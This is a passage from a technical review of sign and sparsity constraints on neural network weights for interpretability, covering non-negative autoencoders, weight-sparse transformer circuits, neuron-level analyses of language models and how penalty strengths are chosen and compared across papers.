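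After 50 rounds of training, Pinto and Paquette removed duplicate and redundant filters and kept the best 132. They compared the network with an earlier model of 13 patterns that researchers wrote with a human expert's help. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the expert's labels (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.319 for the network and 0.330 for the expert patterns on the same test data. The network scored 0.541 on its training data, so some of its patterns did not carry over to new examples.

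The learned patterns also had many more positive features, an average of 12.0 compared with 4.9 for expert patterns of the same length, even though one penalty was meant to prevent this. Reading the whole model would mean reading about 1,600 conditions instead of about 65. None of the expert's patterns was among the learned ones, and a learned pattern differed from an expert one in 13.5 entries on average.

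Pinto and Paquette did not test the explanations on people, but they planned two experiments. In forward simulation, participants would predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they would say how to change an input so that the output changes.

### What people can do with weights

Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, ran both kinds of task with 340 participants, who completed 27,600 trials. Participants saw six attributes of a wine or a mushroom and had to work out how a small neural network would classify it. One group saw the weights of a linear approximation to the network, another saw a decision tree, and a third saw both.

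Weights helped participants most on the wine data, where attributes had roughly linear effects, while the decision tree helped most on the mushroom data, where the effects were less linear. Participants did worse at counterfactual simulation than at forward simulation because they had to reason backwards from the outcome. So even six weights can be hard to use when they don't suit the task or the data, and a receptive field on MNIST has 784 weights.

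The weights in this study belonged to an approximation of the network, not the network itself, and Rawshan and colleagues did not compare non-negative weights with weights of mixed sign. Their tasks would suit that comparison. One could train two equally accurate networks, one with a penalty on negative weights and one without, and measure how well people predict each network's output.

Without such a test, a clear picture is weak evidence for the penalty, because other methods also produce clear pictures. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (2025) describes a one-layer digit classifier trained with no penalty on negative weights, using a loss that pulls each class's weights towards the centre of that class. The weights look like the digits, and those for most pixels near the edge are almost exactly zero. Test accuracy was 92.49%, compared with 92.50% for the usual loss. The pictures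 show whole digits rather than parts, but they are at least as easy to recognise as strokes and dots.

A clear heat map can also mislead readers about which pixels affect the prediction. Zimmermann and Loho also tested their heat maps from the non-negative streams of VGG16 by removing pixels, highest-ranked first, and tracking the effect on the prediction. On one version of this test, where higher is better, the map whose brightest point fell on the object most often scored 0.165, below a random map's 0.203. On another version, the two scored almost the same. A different map from the same streams scored 0.300, close to the best existing method's 0.317, but its brightest point fell on the object in only 83.6% of images.

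### From ten units to large networks

Ayinde and Zurada say they kept the traced digit network small because the full MNIST data would need larger hidden layers and "this may limit network interpretability". The traced network has 7,970 weights, while their classifier for all ten digits has 157,784. A pixel can influence a class along 100 routes in the small network and 3,920 in the large one. They report the 97.4% accuracy for the large network but give the detailed explanation for the small one, so they don't show both in the same network.

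The small examples show that the penalty can produce weights that a person can at least partly follow. A person might not be able to do the same in a network twenty times larger, even if each receptive field were equally clear, because they would have to remember 196 receptive fields instead of ten, as well as how the next layer combines them.

Non-negative weights can also make deep networks hard to train. In *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* (2026), a deep network with non-negative weights and standard gradient training stayed near chance accuracy on all three data sets. A version with layer-skipping connections and other stabilising changes did well on one data set, but its accuracy fell substantially when the researchers removed its smallest weights. These experiments used a hard constraint, and a soft penalty might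 cause fewer problems.

One way around the difficulty is to constrain only the last layer of a large network. Hu, Duan and colleagues (2025) did this for image classifiers, including one for ImageNet, in *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability via Bayesian Non-negative Decision Layer*, and report accuracy at least as good as that of the ordinary networks. They give each output weight an exponential prior distribution, which rules out negative values and favors small ones, much like an L1 penalty on non-negative weights. The constrained layer can show which features support a class, but the layers that compute those features remain unconstrained.

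For large networks, researchers have also begun to replace human readers with automated scores. *Circuit Insights* (2025) compares weight-based descriptions of language model features with descriptions based on the inputs that activate those features. Averaged over the ten layers tested, the weight-based descriptions scored 0.63 for clarity, and the two activation-based baselines scored 0.46 and 0.50. Weights can therefore be a useful source of explanations in large models, but the comparison did not test whether non-negative weights are easier to describe than weights of mixed sign.

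## Sparse weights of either sign in language models

Another way to make weights easier to read is to limit how many are nonzero and let those have either sign. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

The models are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer predicts the next token (a word, part of a word or symbol) from the tokens before it. For each token it stores a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each position in the list is a channel. Attention layers and MLP layers alternate, each reading from the channels and adding to them. Attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. MLP layers process each token separately with hidden units, which researchers usually call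 neurons.

### Limiting the number of weights

The L0 norm of a set of weights is the number that are not zero. Gradient descent can't lower this number directly, because a small change to a nonzero weight doesn't change the count. Gao and colleagues therefore limited it after each training step by keeping the entries of each weight matrix with the largest absolute values and setting the rest to zero. The NNSAE with $\alpha = 1$ also resets weights after each step, but it selects them by sign rather than size.

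An L1 penalty can produce the same zeros, but it also shrinks the weights that remain. Suppose four weights would settle at 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and −0.1 without any constraint, each with the simple quadratic loss used earlier. A limit of two nonzero weights gives (0.9, −0.7, 0, 0). An L1 penalty with $\lambda = 0.3$ gives (0.6, −0.4, 0, 0). With the penalty, one also has to find by trial which $\lambda$ leads to the desired number of zeros, whereas an L0 limit sets that number in advance. (The large weights in Gao and colleagues' models do shrink a little, because their optimiser includes ordinary weight decay.)

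Training still computes an update for every weight, so a weight that has been set to zero can become nonzero again if its update makes it large enough to be among those kept. Gao and colleagues started with dense matrices and gradually tightened the limit on nonzero weights over the first half of training. They also tried adding a smooth approximation of the L0 norm to the loss, but this gave slightly worse language models at every level of sparsity.

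Most of their models had eight layers and 2,048 channels, and all were trained on Python code. The models also limited activations mildly, keeping only the quarter with the largest absolute values at each point where a layer reads or writes. Negative activations could therefore survive as easily as positive ones.

### Finding the circuit for one task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they looked for a circuit, the smallest part of the network that can do the task on its own.

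The pruning method gives every node an on/off switch. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention layer, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training data. An optimiser adjusts the switches to reduce both the task loss and the number of nodes left on. Because a switch has no useful gradient, the optimiser uses the gradient of a sigmoid instead. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 0.86 for the correct token. Circuit size is the number of nonzero weights (edges) between the remaining nodes.

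Gao and colleagues compared sparse and dense models that predicted Python code equally well. The sparse model's circuits had, on average across the tasks, about a sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's at any given task loss. When they removed only the circuit from the sparse model, performance on the task collapsed, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient.

A sparse model, however, needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense one of similar ability, both in training and in use. One reason is that graphics chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the hardware for such blocks performs about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues think sparse models of this kind are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

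For a model of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the language model worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives smaller circuits and a better model. Gao and colleagues could not yet scale these sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability.

Sparser weights can also make the activity of a circuit's nodes harder to explain. In another test, Gao and colleagues allowed each node only two values, one for on and one for off. The task loss generally rose more in models with fewer nonzero weights. In these models, a reader more often has to explain how active a node is, as well as whether it is active.

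### A circuit that needs negative weights

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In its first step, two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening quote. One is a quote detector, positive for either kind of quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so its sign distinguishes the two.

An attention head then carries the quote type to the end of the string. The current token has a query, and every token up to that point has a key and a value. The head multiplies the query by each key, turns the products into shares that sum to one, and uses the shares to average the values. In this circuit, the query is a positive constant and the key comes from the quote detector, so the opening quote gets most of the total. The value comes from the type neuron, so the last token receives a positive number after a double quote and a negative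 number after a single quote. The output layer uses the sign to predict the matching closing quote.

One node that the head writes to is negative inside single-quoted strings, positive inside double-quoted ones and near zero outside strings, even on ordinary code unrelated to the task. The path from a single quote to this node must include a negative weight, because if all the weights on it were non-negative, the quote could only raise the node's value.

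The task doesn't require negative weights. A network could use one non-negative signal for each kind of quote and compare the two logits in the softmax, as in the XOR example. But two signals would need roughly twice as many connections, so a limit on the number of weights, whatever their sign, probably favours the single signed channel.

The negative weights in this circuit make it only slightly harder to understand, because cancellation is easy to spot among so few weights. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which belong to the circuit, so a reader can list them all. Gao and colleagues did not train a version with non-negative weights, so their results don't show whether a sign constraint would make such circuits easier to follow.

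### Predicting a mistake from the weights

Gao and colleagues used a circuit to predict errors, whereas Ayinde and Zurada explained their classifier's errors only after seeing them. The task was to decide whether a list in Python needs one closing bracket or two. In the circuit, one attention channel detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages this signal over all preceding tokens. A second head classifies the list as nested when the average is high.

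Tokens without brackets lower the average, so a long nested list should look like a flat one. The unpruned model made this mistake on long lists. It also added an extra bracket to a flat list when Gao and colleagues put a comment with unmatched opening brackets before it. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on the long lists, which suggests that they count brackets in a similar way.

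Each circuit that Gao and colleagues examined took a researcher about a day to understand. This one was much less tidy than the circuit for strings. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and they left out some attention channels and neurons with a further 1,217 connections. Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace this circuit without examples of the task to guide the search.

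### Can one trust a pruned circuit?

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. On two tasks that required choosing a pronoun, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense model. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

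The researcher then changed a pronoun task into nonsense, so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, though it needed about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task. There was no reason for the full model to contain a mechanism for this rule, so pruning must have assembled one from parts that serve other purposes.

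Some nodes also changed their meaning. One was negative for female names in the pruned circuit but positive for male names in the full model, so a reader who interpreted its sign from the circuit would have misunderstood its role.

Pruned circuits could also behave differently from the full model on new examples. In another task, a sentence mentions two people and the model must choose "him" or "her" to match the first. The researcher pruned one model 100 times using only sentences where the two people had different genders. On those sentences, a circuit can succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender, but this rule fails when the genders match. Many of the circuits failed completely on same-gender sentences, although the full model was right 81% of the time.

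One commenter on the post suggests that cancellation may explain such results. With many nodes to choose from, pruning can remove important ones whose effects cancel in just the way that produces the right answer. The commenter recommends testing circuits by removing random or adversarially chosen subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, instead of all of them together.

These results are evidence against the pruning method, not against training with sparse weights. The replication's circuits may also have been less faithful because it set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average activation. The researcher tried averages too, but this usually produced much larger circuits, with about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. Gao and colleagues concede that their own circuits don't fully pass stricter tests of faithfulness. The criticism applies less to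 the bracket experiment because its predictions held in the unpruned model.

Another approach is to study one weight at a time. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* describes two complementary checks on whether a single weight is interpretable, and applies them to sparse models of code and stories and to dense models for comparison. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models passed, far more than in the dense models.

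### From sparse models to existing ones

Because sparse models take so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using a small one to explain an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate each dense layer's activations into those of the matching sparse layer and back. The training aims to keep predictions accurate when a calculation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

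Gao and colleagues tested this on a dense model with four layers. In the sparse model, they switched the quote-type channel from its double-quote value to its single-quote value, then used a bridge to translate the change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. A similar change to a channel that separates "while True" from "return True" also had the expected effect, but a weaker one. They call these results preliminary.

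A more common way to study an existing language model is to train a sparse autoencoder on its activations. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) argued for studying units other than individual neurons, because neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. Sparse autoencoders aim to have few features active at once, but they don't restrict the number of nonzero weights. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such features, lists an autoencoder for the model Gemma-2B that has 16,384 features with ReLU activations, which can't be negative. The decoder's weights can have either sign, so one active feature can still cancel part of another's contribution. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) uses a form of matrix factorisation in which the amount of each feature also can't be negative, but the feature itself may combine neurons with positive and negative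 weights.

### One neuron, two signs

Several studies from 2026 have gone back to analyzing neurons directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as those made of autoencoder features. In these studies, the sign of a neuron's activation matters as well as its size.

In many current language models, a neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, a gate $g$ and a second sum $u$, and combines them:

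$$h = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}\,u.$$

The gate is open when $g$ is positive. With $g = 3$, the activation $h$ is about 5.7 for $u = 2$ and about −5.7 for $u = -2$. The neuron then adds $h\mathbf{w}$ to the residual stream, where $\mathbf{w}$ is a fixed list of weights, so it can push the stream in opposite directions for different inputs.

Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* treats these two directions separately and calls them poles. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A main job can include offshoots. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then grew during training to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself".

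Cammarata says that the figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job, and offers them only as a rough guide. A neuron that detects one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two clean poles, so the figures don't mean that 90% of neurons have a single job.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from Goodfire, measured which activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that runs only some groups of its neurons, the experts, for each token. Most of a neuron's influence came from the top 3% and the bottom 3% of its activations, so a description that covered only positive activations would miss much of what it does. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero for each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues also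 had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Given a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This does not show that each neuron contributes only one concept, because a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

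In one of their examples, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. Its activations are negative in both cases, so it adds $-\mathbf{w}$, where $\mathbf{w}$ is the neuron's output weights. Someone who read only $\mathbf{w}$ would wrongly conclude that the neuron suppresses "John".

Neurons can also be useful without an autoencoder. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

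These studies used ordinary models, trained without any of the weight constraints described here. If the findings hold up, a unit can have one describable job without a penalty on negative weights or a limit on their number. But a reader would still have very many units to consider. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families without mixture-of-experts layers, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1. The count doesn't test Cammarata's figure of 90%, which inneratom-ai plans to test in a separate study with labelled neurons.

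## How the penalties were chosen and how far the results can be compared

Anyone using one of these penalties has to decide which weights to penalize, how strongly, and how to tell whether the result is better. The table lists these choices for six systems.

| System | Layers | Weights charged | Norm | Strength | Basis for the choice | Measures reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSAE, 2010 | Single shared matrix | Negative | L2, hard at the final setting | α = 1 | Sweep of five values | Hoyer's measure for weights and codes, reconstruction error |
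| NCAE, 2016 | Both autoencoder layers, then softmax only | Negative | L2, soft | 0.003 | Trial and error over a range | One count of negative weights, histograms, Hoyer's measure, average activity, reconstruction error, accuracy |
| L1/L2-NCSAE, 2018 | Both autoencoder layers | Negative | Smoothed L1 plus L2, soft | 0.0003 and 0.003 | 9,000 held-out images | Histograms, average activity, reconstruction error, accuracy |
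| Wong and colleagues, 2021 | Output | Both signs | L1 plus L2, soft | Varies by task | Sparsest layer within a set loss of accuracy | Nonzero weights, accuracy, human predictions |
| PIP-Net, 2023 | Output | Negative | None, hard | None | None needed | Share of zero weights, accuracy, consistency of prototypes |
| Gao and colleagues, 2025 | Every weight matrix | Both signs | L0, hard | About 1 weight in 1,000 nonzero | Fixed before training | Nonzero weights, circuit size, loss |

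### Choosing a strength

Lemme and colleagues tried five strengths between 0 and 1 and adopted α = 1, although it was not the best setting on any of their measures. α = 0 gave the lowest error and the sparsest codes, and α = 0.3 gave the sparsest weights, by a negligible margin. They chose 1 because they wanted no negative weights. That is a reasonable aim, but they could have settled on it without the sweep. They also reported the sweep's errors on the test images, which can make the chosen setting look better than it is. That did not happen here, because α = 1 had the highest error of the five.

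For the NCAE, Hosseini-Asl and colleagues tried a range of values for each parameter and looked for those that minimised the reconstruction error and the full training loss. The full loss is a poor guide because it contains the penalty. Its lowest value for a given strength is

$$V(\alpha) = \min_{\mathbf{W},\mathbf{b}}\left[J_E + \beta J_{KL} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\sum f(w)\right].$$

For any fixed set of weights, raising α cannot lower the quantity in brackets, so $V(\alpha)$ cannot fall as α grows. If training reaches the minimum, the smallest α in the range therefore gives the lowest $V(\alpha)$ or ties for it. Reconstruction error on the training data is also usually lower with a weak penalty. The chosen value, 0.003, was the lowest of the three tried on the ORL faces, where 0.3 gave the clearest parts.

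Ayinde and Zurada used a better procedure, choosing both penalty strengths and the two activation sparsity settings on 9,000 held-out images. Retraining on the whole set did not change the balance between the reconstruction error and the penalties, because that error is an average over images. But they don't name the quantity they compared on the held-out images. They write that the strengths must enforce non-negativity and give good classification, but they don't explain how they weighed one against the other.

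If accuracy was used to choose the strength of the L1 term, it could hardly have settled the choice. An accuracy of 97.4% measured on 9,000 images has a standard error of about 0.17 percentage points, and Ayinde later cut the strength to a third of its value with no visible effect on accuracy.

Some researchers choose settings by examining the components the network learns. In *Audible Networks*, Burred and Cella (2025) use non-negative autoencoders to split a recording into sounds that a composer can edit. They train on one recording at a time and want the network to fit it as closely as possible, so they don't need a validation set. They compare optimisers and loss functions partly by how easily they can explain the resulting components. This method judges interpretability directly, but another person might choose different settings.

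### Why validation loss can't pick the most readable network

Validation loss measures how well a network predicts data it did not train on, so two networks that make identical predictions have the same validation loss, even if one is much easier to read. In a softmax layer, adding the same constant to all of a feature's weights changes how many are zero or negative but not the predictions. Validation loss therefore can't be used to choose the strength of a one-sided penalty on that layer.

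In an autoencoder, the penalty changes the predictions. It can lower the validation loss if the network would otherwise overfit, but the strength that best prevents overfitting may not give readable weights. A small network trained on 60,000 digits overfits little, so the validation loss will tend to be lowest with a weak penalty. In the 2010 sweep, choosing by validation loss would have selected the network with no penalty, which had the least sparse weights.

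Wong and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the sparsest layer whose validation accuracy met a threshold. This rule works only if the candidates are close together. Lemme and colleagues would still have chosen α = 0 if they had accepted any error up to 5% above the lowest, because the next strength they tried raised the error by 39%.

### The same baselines in three papers

A third set of MNIST results helps show how comparable the 2016 and 2018 papers are. *Sparse Representation Learning of Data by Autoencoders with L1/2 Regularization* (Li, Zurada and Wu, 2018) proposes an autoencoder that penalises hidden activity and compares it with several of the same baselines. All three papers stack two autoencoders with about 200 and 20 hidden units and average over ten runs. Each cell gives accuracy in percent before and after fine-tuning.

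| Autoencoder | Hosseini-Asl and colleagues | Ayinde and Zurada | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCAE | 84.83 → 97.91 | 84.4 → 97.4 | – |
| SAE | 52.81 → 97.29 | 73.5 → 97.7 | 80.21 → 97.36 |
| Denoising | 11.26 → 97.11 | 55.1 → 97.2 | 83.00 → 97.03 |
| Dropout | 16.77 → 96.73 | 17.2 → 96.4 | 75.60 → 96.43 |

Before fine-tuning, the NCAE's accuracy is similar in both papers, but the denoising autoencoder's differs by 72 percentage points. The NCAE's large lead at this stage therefore depends mostly on how well each group trained the other networks. Li and colleagues' autoencoder, which had no penalty on negative weights, reached 86.47% before fine-tuning, more than the NCAE in either paper.

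The SAE's three results fit the earlier explanation that weight decay overwhelmed its second autoencoder. All three papers report β = 3, and the two that state the SAE's weight decay report 0.003. But Ayinde and Zurada dropped the factor of ½ from the reconstruction error, which halves the relative strength of a given weight decay. Li and colleagues kept the ½ but set the target activity to 0.1 instead of 0.05, which gives the second autoencoder larger activities to reproduce. Accuracy was higher in both cases. Nobody varied these settings one at a time, so other differences may have contributed.

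The NCAE beat the SAE after fine-tuning in 2016 but trailed it in 2018. Random starting weights don't explain the reversal, because the standard deviation between runs was at most 0.13 points for both networks in both papers, while the NCAE's average fell by about 0.5 points and the SAE's rose by about 0.4. Something in the set-up must have changed the ranking. Repeated runs of one set-up can't show how changing it would affect the ranking, so a small p-value within one paper doesn't guarantee that the ranking will hold in the next.

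The Reuters results are even less stable. In 2016 the NCAE came first with 81.15%. Li and colleagues used the same layer sizes and the same method of selecting 200 words, but all three baselines beat that score: the SAE got 81.97%, the denoising autoencoder 81.45% and the dropout autoencoder 82.27%. One known difference is that Li and colleagues used a linear output in their autoencoder for this data set, whereas the NCAE has a sigmoid.

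On NORB, the 2018 networks had 1,024 inputs instead of 2,048. The NCAE scored 6.1 points lower than in 2016, and the SAE scored 5.9 points lower. Both drops are much larger than the gap of about half a point between the two networks, so NORB scores can be meaningfully compared only within each paper.

The baselines did not always match in size either. The adversarial autoencoder in the 2018 paper reached 91.2% on MNIST with layers of 1,000 units, but 83.67% with layers of 196.

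Reconstruction errors must be converted to the same scale before they can be compared. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues report 4.38 for the NNSAE with 196 hidden units, which corresponds to a mean squared error of 0.0112 per pixel. This is lower than the 0.0151 that Lemme and colleagues measured with 100 units, which is plausible given the extra hidden units. Ayinde and Zurada measured the error on training images, so their result cannot be converted into a test error.

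### Measures of sparsity that disagree

The three autoencoder papers use "sparse" for several different properties. In the 2010 sweep, the penalty made the weights sparser but the codes less sparse, according to Hoyer's measure.

The 2016 and 2018 papers measure activation sparsity by the Kullback-Leibler term from the training loss and treat lower values as sparser. But this term measures distance from the target activity. With a target of 0.05, a unit with an average activity of 0.01 scores 0.041, and one with 0.14 scores 0.043. These scores are almost equal, although the second unit is fourteen times as active as the first. A network could also improve its score by making its least active units more active.

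*DeepHoyer* endorses Hoyer's measure for weights on the basis of a survey, *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008). In that survey, only the Gini index, better known as a measure of income inequality, meets all six criteria. Hoyer's measure does not, because repeating a list changes the score. For example, (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1, but (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) scores 0.77. This matters for short lists, such as a feature's weights to a few classes, but matters little for receptive fields. A field with 100 equal nonzero weights among 1,024 inputs scores 0.71, and one with 200 among 2,048 scores 0.70.

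The choice of summary statistic can matter more than the sparsity formula. Li and colleagues argue that their receptive fields are sparser than the SAE's by comparing the highest scores, 0.82 and 0.67, and reporting that 84 of their 196 fields exceed the SAE's highest. These figures don't show how the other 112 fields compare with the SAE's. A score of 0.82 corresponds to about 34 equal nonzero weights out of 784, so even Li and colleagues' sparsest field was less sparse than the NNSAE's average field.

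None of these scores depends on the sign of the weights, and there is little evidence about sign. The 2016 paper gives a single count of negative weights, and the 2018 paper gives only histograms, which don't show how many weights lie just below zero.

All three classification papers also plot the codes in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar examples close together, and judge by eye how well the classes separate. These plots are evidence about the codes, but not about whether a person can read the weights.

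### Penalties with a square root

L1 and L2 are not the only options. An L1/2 penalty charges for the square root of a quantity, so its push grows as the quantity nears zero. Li and colleagues apply it to the average activity $q_k$ of each hidden unit:

$$J = J_E + \beta\sum_k \sqrt{q_k} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\sum w^2.$$

With the β of 0.01 that Li and colleagues used, the penalty pushes a unit's average activity down with a gradient of 0.01 when that activity is 0.25, and 0.05 when it is 0.01. The penalty has no target activity, unlike the Kullback-Leibler term, so only the rest of the loss keeps a unit active. Positive and negative weights both get ordinary weight decay. Li and colleagues took the penalty strengths from an earlier paper on an L1 version of the same idea and did not tune them for the new penalty.

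One can also apply the square root to the weights. For a weight with loss $\frac{1}{2}(w-a)^2$ and penalty $\lambda\sqrt{|w|}$, the lowest total loss is at exactly zero whenever

$$|a| \leq \tfrac{3}{2}\lambda^{2/3}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the L1/2 penalty sets every weight with $|a|$ up to about 0.32 to zero but shrinks a weight of 0.9 only to 0.85. An L1 penalty with the same $\lambda$ sets weights up to 0.1 to zero and shrinks 0.9 to 0.8. In principle, L1/2 therefore separates large weights from small ones more cleanly.

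*Block-Sparse Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) tests this idea on large speech-recognition networks. The researchers expected L1/2 to remove unimportant weights without the loss of accuracy that comes from shrinking large ones. They combined each penalty with pruning, which removes small weights during training. L1/2 left slightly more weights at zero than L1 (90.3% compared with 89.1%), but its error rate was clearly higher (18.50% compared with 17.28%). Pruning alone did about as well as L1 with pruning.

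Square-root penalties also make the results depend more on the starting weights. Their push toward zero grows without limit as a weight approaches zero, so a weight that starts near zero can get stuck there even if a larger value would lower the total loss.

### Building non-negativity into the weights

Reparameterisation is an alternative to penalising negative weights. It involves training an unrestricted number $v$ and computing the weight from it with a function that never returns a negative value. This removes the need to choose a penalty strength, but the choice of function affects how many weights reach zero.

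Alheit, Kumar and Peirlinck (2026), in *CANN–EUCLID*, use the softplus function,

$$w = \ln(1 + e^v).$$

They use a small network to find a formula for the energy that a rubber-like material or soft tissue stores when it deforms. Each path through the network is one term of the formula, so a person can read the result directly. They keep the weights non-negative mainly for physical reasons. This ensures polyconvexity, a property that helps guarantee that the equations of elasticity have a solution.

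A softplus weight gets close to zero but never reaches it. It is 0.0067 for $v = -5$ and 0.000045 for $v = -10$. Alheit and colleagues therefore obtain sparsity in stages. They first train without a sparsity penalty, so that no term is lost merely because it started small. They then add a penalty on each term's coefficient raised to the power 0.25, which favours zeros more strongly than a square root. Next they delete every term that contributes less than 0.01% of the energy on average. Finally, they retrain the remaining terms without the penalty, which undoes the shrinkage it caused.

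On simulated data from 12 known formulas, the method found the correct terms for all four that the network could express exactly, and approximated the other eight with the terms available. When the formula is known, researchers can check whether a readable answer is also correct, which they cannot do with photographs of faces.

Zimmermann and Loho used the ReLU, $w = \max(0, v)$, which gives exact zeros. But once $v$ is negative, small changes to it don't affect the loss, so the gradient can't bring the connection back. They initialized every $v$ to the absolute value of a random number, so all started above zero. Unlike the ReLU, clipping sets the stored weight itself to zero, and a later step can raise it again. Egendal and colleagues used the absolute value, $w = |v|$. If training pushes $v$ past zero, $w$ rises again, so it tends to hover near zero without staying there.

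Burred and Cella chose clipping over two alternatives. A penalty on hidden activity raises the share of non-negative weights but can't make them all non-negative, and the multiplicative updates used for NMF require new formulas for every added layer. They also clip the starting weights. Training was much more stable when they clipped both the encoder and the decoder, although they interpret only the decoder. With three or more decoder layers, they also had to add a sparsity term to keep the components from duplicating one another. Anyone who wants distinct parts therefore still has to choose a penalty strength, even with a hard constraint on sign.

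### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

To test a penalty on negative weights fairly, researchers would need to use the same data, number of inputs, layer sizes, scaling of the reconstruction error, activity target and stopping rule for every network. They would include one network with no weight penalty and one with symmetric decay, and spend as much effort tuning these as they spend on the network under test. To isolate the effect of the L1 term in the 2018 penalty, they would also need to include an L2 penalty of matching strength near zero.

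Zimmermann and Loho's MNIST experiment comes closest to a fair comparison of accuracy, since they used the same weight decay throughout and reported the full range over their runs. In the fully connected design, accuracy ranged from 97.64% to 98.49% with all weights non-negative and from 98.07% to 98.63% without the constraint. The medians are almost equal, but the worst constrained run was 0.43 percentage points below the worst unconstrained one. They don't report how many weights were zero.

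Each method with a soft penalty should be tested at several strengths, so that readability can be compared at equal accuracy. The results should include the share of weights below zero and the share within a stated distance of zero, for every layer, before and after fine-tuning. In the softmax layer, these shares should be computed after subtracting each feature's median weight.

It would also help to measure cancellation directly, by multiplying each weight by its input and calculating what share of the total absolute contribution is negative. In the three-input example with weights of 8, −8 and 1, the contributions are 7.2, −7.2 and 0.5, so the share is 48%. An average of this share over real inputs would count many tiny negative weights according to their combined contribution and exclude weights from pixels that are always black.
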